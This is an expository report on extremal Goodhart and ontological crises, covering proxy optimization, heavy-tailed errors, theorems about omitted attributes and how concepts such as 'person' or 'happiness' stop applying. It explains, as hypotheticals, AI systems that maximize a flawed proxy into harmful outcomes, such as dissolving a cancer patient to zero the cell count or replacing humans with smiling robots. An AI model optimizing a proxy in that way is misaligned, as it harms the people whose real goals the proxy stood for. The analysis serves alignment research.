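# Extremal Goodhart and ontological crises: two ways a concept in a goal can stop applying

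## Proxies, optimization and the range in which a concept applies

Extremal Goodhart and ontological crises are two ways in which a goal can stop guiding the agent that holds it, because a goal consists of concepts and a concept works only under certain conditions. An agent here is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person, a central bank or a computer program. Extremal Goodhart occurs when an agent optimizes a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants and so reaches situations unlike those in which the stand-in was a good guide. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new picture of the world in which its goal, worded in terms of the old picture, has no settled meaning. Both terms come from research on artificial agents, where somebody has to write the goal down, but people and institutions have the same problems.

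### Goal, proxy and optimization pressure

The goal, V, is what somebody wants. We can treat V as a function that assigns a number V(s) to every possible state s of the world, with higher numbers for better states. A proxy, U, is another function on the same states that, unlike V, somebody can measure or calculate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who knows too little about V to act on it, and so acts on U. Similarly, a basketball scout wants players of great ability, which shows only over years of games, but can measure their height now. Height is a reasonable proxy because taller people tend to play better.

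Sometimes the difficulty lies in specifying a goal rather than measuring it. A program that learns needs an explicit mathematical function to maximize, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write one for human preferences, which are vague, change with context and leave many edge cases unspecified. The best anyone can write is a proxy U that correlates with V. They also doubt that a single person usually has a coherent V, because experiments find that people's choices systematically violate the axioms of expected-utility theory. If they are right, V is a convenient fiction, but it is hard to do without because a proxy can only be wrong relative to some target.

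Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects or brings about states with a high U. One measure of it is a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant let the regulator admit only states where U(s) ≥ c, so a higher c means more pressure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also use a threshold and let it grow without limit, while Maier and colleagues keep the top fraction α of proxy values and let α shrink toward zero. Another measure is the number of options the process chooses from. Suppose the scout measures k people drawn at random and signs the tallest. On average, the tallest of k people is taller than a fraction k/(k + 1) of the population, which puts the tallest of 9 at about the 90th percentile and the tallest of 999 at about the 99.9th. Raising k has much the same effect as raising c, and both measures apply to a scout, to natural selection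 and to a training algorithm.

More optimization pressure can raise or lower V, depending on how U relates to V among the states with the highest U. A correlation among ordinary states does not determine that relation. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a case in which V and the discrepancy between U and V are both normally distributed, V varies more than the discrepancy, and the expected value of V keeps rising as the threshold rises. In another case, the largest discrepancies occur with the smallest values of V, and raising the threshold drives V toward its minimum.

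### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed the problem in monetary policy. According to his *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks in the early 1970s began setting targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. There are several ways to measure money (cash only, or cash plus various kinds of deposit), and each country chose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997,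 that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Goodhart meant the line more or less as a joke, and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He explains it mostly by incentives. People adjust their behaviour to meet a target, and authorities that have set one want to be able to show success. But the same collapse can happen when nobody is gaming anything. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier classification by Garrabrant, distinguish four mechanisms, and note that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The four are described below, with height as U and basketball ability as V.

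- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for the proxy also selects for whatever separates it from the goal: a random man of 2.13 m in his twenties would probably play well but fall short of professional standard, while a man of 1.91 m has won the American professional league's award for most valuable player.
- In extremal Goodhart, very high proxy values occur in states unlike the ordinary ones: Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 m, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
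- In causal Goodhart, somebody raises the proxy by a route that does nothing for the goal, as a coach would who put the whole team in high-heeled shoes.
- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with a different aim manipulates the proxy, like the college player who adds a few centimetres to his listed height to attract scouts.

Under regressional Goodhart, V is lower than one would expect from U, whereas under extremal Goodhart a higher U can go with a lower V. The man of 2.13 m disappoints a scout who expected a star, but he is still a better choice than someone of average height. Wadlow, who had little feeling in his legs and feet, would have been a worse choice than someone of average height. Neither case requires deceit or intervention, since picking from people who already exist is enough.

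Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that the four kinds of Goodhart tend to appear as optimization pressure increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. This is a rule of thumb, and they offer no proof. If it holds even approximately, a designer who has dealt with regressional Goodhart has learned little about whether the others will appear under stronger optimization.

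### Ontologies

In this report, an ontology is the set of objects, properties and states in an agent's model of the world. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. Stuart Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give examples from physics. Aristotle's physics has elements, natural motions and celestial spheres; Newton's has force, mass and acceleration; relativity has a curved space-time; and quantum mechanics has operators on an infinite-dimensional space. A feature is a property that a model can represent, such as the colour of an object, the pressure of a gas or the number of cancer cells in a body.

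Stating a goal in an ontology lets an agent use the goal to plan. The agent uses its model to predict the state that would follow an action, then evaluates that state with a utility function, u, which assigns a number to each state. This evaluation works only if u and the model use the same terms. If u refers to the temperature of a room, the agent needs a model in which rooms have temperatures. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that anyone who assigns utilities to states by hand must also understand the ontology, which is likely if the programmer designed it and much less likely if the agent learned it from experience.

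De Blanc considers defining u on the agent's sensor readings instead, but finds this unsatisfactory. The readings would keep their meaning whatever the agent came to believe about the world, so the designer could do without an ontology. But people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and the readings are only a proxy for those surroundings, one that the agent may try to manipulate.

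Demski and Garrabrant think that everything people want exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. From the standpoint of fundamental physics, these things are "less real" than atoms and quarks. They see an advantage in this, because human values can then survive a revolution in physics. For example, people still wanted comfortable chairs after the discovery of quantum mechanics. But it also means that human goals are defined in the loose terms of ordinary life.

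### Concepts and their range of application

Armstrong argues in *Reward splintering for AI design* that most descriptive words stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together, rather than for one fundamental thing. His example is happiness. Happy people typically feel a sense of well-being, smile, say in surveys that they are happy, and have certain chemicals active in their brains. They are also living creatures with a continuous experience and identity, which is so reliably true that nobody thinks to mention it. As long as these features occur together, it makes no practical difference which of them the word "really" refers to.

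The features that usually accompany happiness do not always occur together. A person whose facial muscles are frozen can clearly be happy without smiling. A person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, is a harder case. A program that prints "I am happy" forever has one of the features and apparently none of the others. Armstrong is inclined to extend the word to the person with amnesia and to use another term for the program, though he treats at least the program as a judgement call. The choice matters little if the word is only a description, but it matters a great deal if happiness is part of an agent's goal, because the agent could freely sacrifice the happiness of anyone who fell outside the definition.

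A concept's range of application is the set of circumstances in which it is clear whether the concept applies, and knowing this serves the concept's purpose. The program is outside the range of happiness because it is unclear whether the concept applies to it. Wadlow is clearly tall, but he is outside the range in which a scout can use tallness, because knowing that he is tall doesn't help the scout.

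Newtonian mechanics has such a range, and we can calculate where it ends. The theory is accurate except at extreme speeds, at extreme energies or in extreme gravity. For example, it gives momentum as p = mv, mass times velocity, while relativity gives p = γmv, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. At 30 km/s, about the speed of the Earth in its orbit, γ exceeds 1 by five parts in a billion, so the two formulas agree for almost any purpose. At a tenth of the speed of light they differ by half a percent. At nine tenths, γ is about 2.3, and the Newtonian figure is less than half the correct one.

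Nothing in the formula p = mv indicates the speed at which it becomes inaccurate. It gives a number at every speed, and a physicist who had only measured slow objects would have no particular reason to distrust the number for fast ones. The speed at which the error matters also depends on what the result is used for. Navigation satellites travel at about 4 km/s, much slower than the Earth orbits the Sun, but their clocks need a relativistic correction of about 38 microseconds a day because receivers find their position by timing signals, and light travels 300 metres in a microsecond. The same discrepancy is negligible for an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will stand.

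A concept in an agent's goal can stop applying because the world moves outside the concept's range or because the agent's model changes. Either can happen without the other. *Reward splintering for AI design* draws a similar distinction for AI systems. Features that used to go together may stop doing so because the system has understood more, or because its own actions have broken the link between them. Armstrong illustrates the second cause with a system whose task is to enforce the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons outside the system's control. Once the system is powerful enough to influence the law, "enforce the law" no longer refers to the same conduct.

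The same contrast appears in Newton's case. A physicist who knows only Newtonian mechanics and builds a machine that drives protons to nine tenths of the speed of light has moved part of the world outside the range where the model applies, without changing the model. If a physicist instead reads Einstein in 1905 and is convinced, the model changes while carts and planets move as they did before. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Armstrong names energy and inertial mass as concepts that needed a Newtonian universe to make sense, until the constancy of the speed of light broke them. An agent with a goal about inertial mass would have had to work out what the goal now referred to, a predicament de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

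## How strong optimization drives the world out of a proxy's range

An agent that optimizes a proxy can leave the proxy's range without intending to. The states with the highest U are often rare, so people have had little chance to check how U relates to V in them. Garrabrant devised a small mathematical example that shows the whole process.

### A correlation inside a boundary

Suppose that U and V are normal variables with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that the only possible states are points inside a circle of radius 4, where U² + V² < 16. (Garrabrant doesn't specify numbers; these are chosen for convenience.) The circle excludes about three points in a thousand, and the correlation among the remaining points is still 0.79. Someone who looked at a few hundred random points would reasonably conclude that U is a good guide to V.

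An agent draws k points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. When k is 20, that point has a U of about 1.87 on average. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected V at a given U is 0.8U, so the chosen point has an expected V of about 1.5, well above the average of 0. The circle hardly matters yet, because at U = 1.87 it allows any V up to 3.54.

The limit on V matters more as k grows. At a given U, V cannot exceed √(16 − U²), which falls as U rises, while the V predicted from the correlation, 0.8U, keeps rising. The two are equal at U = 3.12, and beyond that point the predicted V is impossible.

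| U | V predicted from the correlation | Largest possible V | Average V | Draws for an even chance of a U this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87 | 1.50 | 3.54 | 1.50 | 23 |
| 2.90 | 2.32 | 2.75 | 2.08 | 800 |
| 3.50 | 2.80 | 1.94 | 1.67 | 140,000 |
| 3.90 | 3.12 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.5 billion |

The average V peaks at about 2.08, near U = 2.9, and then declines. As U approaches 4, the ceiling approaches 0 and forces V to 0, which is also the average V of a random point. An agent with unlimited draws therefore does no better than one that picks at random.

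The highest U in the circle is at (4, 0), whether the correlation is 0.8, 0.99 or negative. The correlation only affects how common the different points are, and so how many random draws the agent needs to get close to the edge. Here it needs an enormous number, but an agent that can build the state it wants can go directly to (4, 0).

Regression to the mean is a different problem, which remains if we remove the circle and keep the correlation. The point with the highest U out of 1.5 billion then has a U slightly above 6 and an expected V of about 4.9. That is about a fifth lower than U, so anyone who used U as an estimate of V would be disappointed. But expected V still rises with U, so the agent should keep selecting for higher U. Inside the circle, it would do better to stop near U = 2.9.

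The shape of the boundary also matters. If U and V could each take any value between −4 and 4, the possible states would form a square, and points with U near 4 would have an average V of about 3.1. In the circle, an extreme U limits V because raising one near the edge means lowering the other. The example assumes this tradeoff without explaining it.

### An oversimplified model and a change of regime

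Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes into extremal Goodhart. One is model insufficiency, in which somebody relies on a relationship that is simpler than the true one, either for lack of data or because a simple measure is more convenient. We can write the proxy as the goal plus an error:

U(s) = V(s) + e(s),

where e(s) is small in ordinary states and may be large elsewhere. Their example is a machine-learning system that fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data.

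For example, let V = x − 0.01x³, and suppose that every observation has x between 0 and 1. The cubic term never exceeds 0.01 in that range, so U = x fits the data very well and looks like an excellent proxy. But V peaks at about 3.8, when x is 5.8, and falls back to 0 at x = 10. At x = 20, V is −60 while U is 20. The same formula for V holds throughout, and the proxy fails only because it omits the cubic term.

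The other route is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs between regions:

V = U + p when U ≤ a, and V = U + q when U > a,

where p and q may be very different. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so that the highest readings go with more damage than the lower readings would suggest. Another of their examples is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Robert Wadlow seems to fit here as well, because his height came from a disorder and not from ordinary growth.

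The two routes differ in how much good data can help. Measurements accurate to 0.001 would reveal the cubic term even for x between 0 and 1, so a careful modeller could find the error before anyone optimized U. But no measurement below a, however accurate, would reveal q, so the modeller would need observations from beyond a or an understanding of the mechanism that changes there. On both routes V still has a definite value at the extreme, whereas in concept breakdown it may be unclear what the goal refers to.

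### Errors with heavy tails

Strong selection can also fail when U is V plus a random error that has the same distribution everywhere. Whether it fails depends on the tails of the distributions of V and the error, which describe how quickly large values become improbable. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as a power law does.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of V and has a heavy tail, and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected V of states with U ≥ t tends to the average V of all states as t grows. If the error's tail is very light and V has no upper limit, the expected V instead grows without limit. To illustrate the first result, suppose V is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A U of 20 could come from an error of 20 and a V of 0, or from an error of 18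 and a V of 2. An error above 18 is only 1.37 times as likely as one above 20, while a V above 2 occurs about once in 44 cases. So most states with a U this high have a large error and an ordinary V.

As selection on U becomes stricter, the expected V can also rise before it falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows this for a V spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law. After rising, the expected V drops sharply to the average without selection. Among the top states, U and V become negatively correlated, because a state with a low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that pass a high threshold tend to overshoot it by an amount proportional to its height. The states with low V therefore overshoot most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that in such a setting, with an overall correlation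 of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. But if V and the error are both normal, the correlation among the selected states goes to zero extremely slowly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever it shows them. The proxy, U, is an estimate of users' satisfaction from a model that understates this effect, and its correlation with V is 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one with the highest U has a V of 986, while the highest V is 56,539. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms.

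The theorems about independent errors may not apply in practice because, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, errors seem to depend on V. When they do, light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stricter selection will keep raising the expected V. In one of their examples, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and the error is zero for all other V. Nearly all the states with a very high U then come from that band, so stricter selection cannot raise the expected V above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every V, but its tail is thicker where V is lower. Stricter selection then lowers the expected V without limit.

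A lighter tail can even do more damage. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example where the largest errors occur with the smallest V, the expected V shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold on U and b is larger for lighter tails. Maier and colleagues conclude from this literature that the relative thickness of the tails is probably the main factor, but note that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. They add that the tail of the error can't be determined in practice, because nobody can write V down to compare it with U.

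### Why optimizers push omitted attributes to extremes

Limited resources can produce the competition that Garrabrant's circle assumes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each of which somebody values. V is continuous and increases with every attribute. A function C, which measures how much of a shared resource the state uses, also increases with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ.

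The person who values these attributes can change the world only through a robot, and gives the robot a proxy U that includes some of the attributes and omits the others. U increases with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the state gradually, stays within the possible states, and eventually brings U to its maximum, or as close to it as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works.

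The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, V rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

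Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. V is then 18.8. Moving resources toward revenue and quality raises V until all four attributes are at 5, where V reaches its maximum of 20. But U is only 10 there, and it can still rise to 14.1, with revenue and quality at 7.07 each and the other two at 0. At that point V has fallen to 14.1. The last part of this shift is the most wasteful. When diversity and well-being each go from 1 to 0, the designers lose 2 units of what they value and gain only 0.14 units of revenue and quality combined. The system makes this trade because U doesn't include diversity or well-being.

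Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the state settles at all, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves U unchanged and frees some of the resource. The robot can use the freed resource to increase an attribute that U includes, which raises U. So the original state did not have the highest possible U, and the robot would not have settled there.

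The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proof requires U to increase with the attributes it includes, but doesn't require this of V. The proof therefore also covers a proxy that has no value in itself and is merely correlated with the goal. Let V = x and U = y, and suppose x and y usually go together. If both draw on the same resource, a robot that maximizes y takes the resource away from x until x is at its minimum. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimization. It also gives a reason for the shape of Garrabrant's boundary, since two quantities can rise together while some of the resource is unused, but after that one can rise only if the other falls.

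The model makes these trades easier than they often are in reality, because the robot can choose any combination of attributes that the shared resource allows. A real platform that made its users miserable might lose them and the advertising revenue they bring in. Maximizing revenue would then keep well-being above its minimum, but only to the extent that well-being increased revenue.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

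An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without disaster if the attribute matters little or the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition under which the loss is certain to be large. They require that, for every number v, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly speaking, going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than v.

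Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when this condition holds, for any level v and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, optimizing the proxy eventually brings V down to v or below if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for any robot, since the proof uses only the fact that U goes to its highest value. They also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimized in a way that avoids the loss.

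Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂V/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the gain in V per unit of resource used on it. The sets are compact if V and C are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resource, and the sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows and tends to zero. A robot that keeps adding to the same few attributes then gains less and less V for the resource it takes from the others.

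Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when a proxy does harm. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with V = x + y. The possible states are those with x, y ≥ 0 and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. V is highest at x = y ≈ 3.32, where it is about 6.64. A robot that maximizes the proxy U = x moves to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where V is about 4.25. This lowers V if the robot started at (3, 3), where V is 6, but raises it if the robot started at (2, 2), where V is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

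Starting from (2, 2), the robot does no overall harm because beauty cannot fall below 0. If the minimum were −10, the robot would lower beauty to −10 and end with x at 4.32 and V at −5.68, giving up 10 more units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to worlds like that, where things can get very bad, but does not show whether ours is one.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every V that has a lower bound. With such a V, every state that C allows has at least the value of that bound, and those states extend downward without limit, so they do not form a bounded set. Neth's example replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as x + y did. The robot still goes from (3, 3) to the same corner and still makes things worse, but the compactness condition now fails.

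This objection does not refute the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when the loss can be arbitrarily large, and it cannot be if V is bounded below. But most people who worry about a proxy worry about finite losses, and compactness is the wrong test for those.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every possible state with the highest V has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The robot's final state then does not have the highest V, though it may still be better than the starting state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. The robot's final state must then be worse than the start. In the example with happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the robot lowers V, and fails at (2, 2), where it does not.

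Actual Balance nearly assumes the conclusion. Given that the omitted attributes end at their minimum, it amounts to the claim that the final state is worse than the initial one. It is still useful because people can judge case by case whether it holds. Neth imagines a university department that maximizes its number of publications. More papers might be worth some loss of significance per paper, but no number of papers would make up for their being as insignificant as possible. He finds it plausible that some omitted attributes are like this, because the present world is at least somewhat balanced. But these long-run results don't establish how soon V begins to fall, and a proxy may do a lot of good before then.

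### Extrapolation and the role of optimization

Some people doubt that extremal Goodhart is a form of Goodhart's law. One of Garrabrant's examples is the human taste for sugar. Sugar was scarce where humans evolved, and it went together with nutrition and survival. Once people could eat as much of it as they liked, their health suffered. Readers of his classification replied that sugar had been a perfectly accurate signal of calories, and that our ancestors would have benefited from a modern snack cake. They blamed an open-ended preference for something that is harmful in large amounts. On this view, carrying a relationship beyond the range of the data is just bad extrapolation, and Goodhart's law would cover only cases where the proxy or the goal stays in its familiar range but the two still diverge, as when artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from calories.

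Garrabrant agrees that a mismatch between past data and present conditions is not always an instance of Goodhart's law, because he thinks it depends on the cause. If conditions differ from the data because somebody's optimization has made the proxy U large, then the optimization has caused the proxy to fail.

The critics are right that the error is familiar. Manheim and Garrabrant compare extremal Goodhart to out-of-sample prediction, which means applying a model to cases outside the data used to build it. But optimization makes the error more common. In the circle example, about one random point in 1,200 has a U above 2.9, so a forecaster who sees points at random could ignore that region for a long time. An agent that picks the point with the highest U from 800 random ones ends up there about half the time.

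Optimization also affects the direction of the error. A forecaster who uses a formula in unfamiliar conditions may guess too high or too low, but an agent that picks the option the formula rates highest tends to pick one it rates too high. Unlike the forecaster, who cannot prevent unusual weather, the agent can stop short of the highest U. Quantilizers do this by choosing at random from a top fraction of the options.

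## When a correlation fails and when the concept itself fails

The term extremal Goodhart covers three kinds of failure. In a failed correlation, the proxy and the goal both still have definite values, but a high value of one no longer goes with a high value of the other. In a failed presupposition, the proxy reaches its best value because something everyone took for granted has disappeared. In a missing verdict, the state is so unusual that nobody could say how well it meets the goal, even if they knew every fact about it.

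Garrabrant's circle and the recommendation system that neglects well-being are examples of failed correlations, because both treat V as a function with a value at every state. Robert Wadlow's case is another, since his height and his lack of ability were both definite. Demski and Garrabrant describe this kind of failure as optimization pushing an agent out of the range where the correlation exists. They find it especially worrying because a system's behaviour can change sharply as the system becomes stronger, often with little warning. Even after the correlation fails, somebody who examined the final state closely enough could work out its V and use the result to choose a better proxy.

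### Losing what the proxy presupposes

In Armstrong's example of a failed presupposition, an AI system has to cure cancer. It learns from records of operations in which surgeons cut out growths, each scored roughly by how many cancer cells remained in the patient. Once in use, the system can cut out a growth with a scalpel, cut it out more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. Armstrong gives no numbers, but suppose the scalpel leaves a million cancer cells, the laser a thousand and the acid none. The laser and the acid are both unlike anything in the records, and both score better than the surgeons did, so neither novelty nor a high score distinguishes the better treatment from the lethal one.

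The acid is easy to judge against the goal of a healthy patient, because V is clearly lower for a dead patient than for one with a few remaining cancer cells. The proxy is harder to apply, because it was a count of cancer cells in a patient and there is no longer a patient. Some people might call the sentence "no cancer cells remain in the patient" true because none remain anywhere, while others might say the question no longer arises. A program that counts the cells returns 0 either way, which is the best possible score.

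Dissolving the patient gives the same result as a failed correlation, with U high and V low, but the repair is different. To repair a failed correlation, somebody has to find out how the two quantities behave at the extreme, which usually takes measurements there or an understanding of the mechanism. The designer already knows that dissolving a patient is bad, so she only has to state the condition that the patient is alive afterwards.

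There are many such conditions. The patient should also keep her memory and personality and be able to move. A designer who lists these conditions one at a time can't know when the list is complete, so Armstrong would rather have the system preserve whatever features usually accompany a successful operation.

### Water that is neither liquid nor vapour

At a high enough temperature and pressure, for example, the question of whether water is liquid or vapour has no answer. At ordinary pressure water boils at 100 °C, and the liquid is about 1,600 times as dense as the vapour. At higher pressure it boils at a higher temperature, and the liquid and vapour become more alike. At 100 bar, about a hundred times atmospheric pressure, water boils at 311 °C and the liquid is about 12 times as dense as the vapour. At 200 bar it boils at 366 °C and the liquid is only about 3 times as dense. The difference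 disappears at the critical point, 374 °C and about 221 bar. Above that temperature and pressure, there is no surface between liquid and vapour, and water doesn't boil.

Suppose we heat cold water to 450 °C at a constant 250 bar and then, keeping it at that temperature, lower the pressure to 1 bar. The water starts as a liquid and ends as steam, but it never boils, and nothing happens along the way that could mark the change from one to the other. At 450 °C and 250 bar, the question "liquid or vapour?" has no answer, even with precise measurements of the water's temperature, pressure and density. Physicists have proposed ways to divide the supercritical region into liquid-like and gas-like parts, for example at the temperature where the heat capacity peaks. But other properties peak at other temperatures, and the proposed dividing lines move farther apart with distance from the critical point.

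Suppose an engineer has told a controller to keep the water in a pipe liquid, and the controller brings it to 450 °C and 250 bar. If she wanted a liquid so that bubbles wouldn't damage a pump, she has what she wanted, because no bubbles can form under those conditions. But if she needed the water to carry dissolved salt, the controller has failed her, because hardly any salt dissolves in it. At lower temperatures and pressures, she had no reason to say which purpose she had in mind.

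The concept of a person may have similar gaps. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping people from dying and proposes to copy their brains into computers. Armstrong asks what we should think if the copies were imperfect. They might lose their memories over a year of subjective time and have only stored images and videos to replace them. A better scan would show which memories were left and how the copy behaved, but not whether the original person had survived. In nearly all cases so far, one living body has gone with one continuous stream of memories, so hardly anybody has had to decide which of the two matters.

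Happiness is similar, as we saw with the person who cannot form new memories. But a strange case can still have a clear answer. Armstrong points out that statues of happy people and written stories about very happy people clearly should not count toward a goal of increasing happiness. The cases a concept doesn't settle are among those that keep some of the features people care about and lose others.

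### Features that never varied

An optimizer tends to produce failed presuppositions and missing verdicts because some features were the same in every example it learned from. Armstrong imagines someone training an AI system to tell happy humans from sad ones. The system might end up replacing humans with humanoid robots. Neither the happy humans nor the sad ones in the examples were robots, so nothing in the examples counted against this replacement.

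A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let m be 1 for someone who smiles and 0 for someone who doesn't, and let h be 1 for a human and 0 for anything else. The system learns a happiness score of the form

score = a·m + b·h + c,

where a, b and c are numbers that it adjusts to fit the examples. Every example is a human, so h is always 1. Suppose the happy humans all smile and should score 1, while the sad ones don't smile and should score 0. Then a + b + c = 1 and b + c = 0, so a must be 1 and c must be −b, but b can be any number at all.

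A smiling robot has m = 1 and h = 0, so its score is a + c, which is 1 − b. If b is 1, the robot scores 0, the same as a sad human. If b is 0, it scores 1, the same as a happy human. If b is −1, it scores 2, which is more than any human can score. All three versions fit the examples perfectly. More photographs of people wouldn't help to choose between them, because each would repeat one of the two equations.

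So something other than the examples has to determine b. Gradient descent, a common learning method, can start with all three numbers at 0 and repeatedly change each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Since h is 1 in every example, b and c always change by the same amount and stay equal. They also have to add up to 0, so both end at 0 and the smiling robot scores 1, although nobody chose that score. A real neural network is much more complicated, and its designers usually can't calculate how it will score robots.

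A score that treats robots as happy does no harm as long as the system only sorts photographs of people. It becomes dangerous when an agent acts to raise the score, because the agent can then change h. If smiling robots take fewer resources to maintain than smiling humans, the agent has a reason to change h, just as the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model takes resources away from every attribute that the proxy omits.

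Forbidding all changes to constant features would not solve the problem, since most of those features don't matter. Armstrong describes a driverless car that learns from recorded trips to an airport. In every recording the passengers survived, their luggage arrived intact and the car was yellow. Nothing in the recordings shows that the passengers' survival matters more than the colour of the paint. The system may not even have a feature that corresponds to survival.

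People can correct the car easily, because they have firm views about survival and paint. Armstrong distinguishes such preferences, which people have but did not express in enough detail, from preferences that are underdefined in the people themselves. The system needs more feedback for the first kind, but he thinks that for the second it also needs some way to resolve the ambiguity. The calculation above suggests where underdefined preferences come from. People also learn words from examples, and if every example of a "person" had one body and one stream of memories, their concept may contain something like b, a number that no experience has determined.

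### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most concepts for things in the world have gaps of this kind. The property is called open texture. As Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the way people have used the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

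Waismann's example is a cat in the next room. Somebody who sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr would normally have no doubt that it is a cat. But suppose it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or say that a new species had appeared, and our earlier use of the word doesn't require either description.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because people hesitate over whether to call some men tall. A more precise rule can remove the hesitation, such as calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 m. Shapiro and Roberts contrast this with "mother", an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The woman who produced the egg was once always the woman who carried the child, and she usually brought the child up too. Then medicine made it possible for one woman to carry another's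 egg. A more precise rule written in 1900 would not have helped, because nobody writing it would have had a reason to choose between producing the egg and carrying the child.

*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2023) traces open texture to the incompleteness of every description. However much we say about a cat, we could always add more, and any detail we left out might turn out to matter. Waismann made an exception for mathematics, where the definition of a natural number, for instance, completely settles what counts as one.

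A proxy that a program can maximize is a mathematical formula, so it returns a value for every input in its domain, including inputs from states that nobody foresaw. The goal usually consists of concepts like "mother" and "person", which can stop applying in such states. An agent that uses only the formula will still get a number when this happens, and the number may be very high.

Waismann anticipated the objection that substances and animals don't behave as they do in his examples. He agreed, but answered that they might. That possibility was enough for his purpose of showing that nobody can conclusively verify a statement about the world. It would give an engineer little reason to worry if such cases stayed very improbable, but optimization can make rare states common, as it does in Garrabrant's circle.

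*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI system can do this just by being in use, since its operation creates situations that no fixed encoding of values will fit. This is because the designers could not know which distinctions would matter in those situations. For example, the difference between human-written and machine-written text became an ethical question only after millions of people had started using AI to write. The essay further claims that "helpfulness" is a different concept in a world full of AI-generated misinformation. That is less convincing, since people there could still want accurate and useful answers and only find them harder to recognize, which would be a failed correlation.

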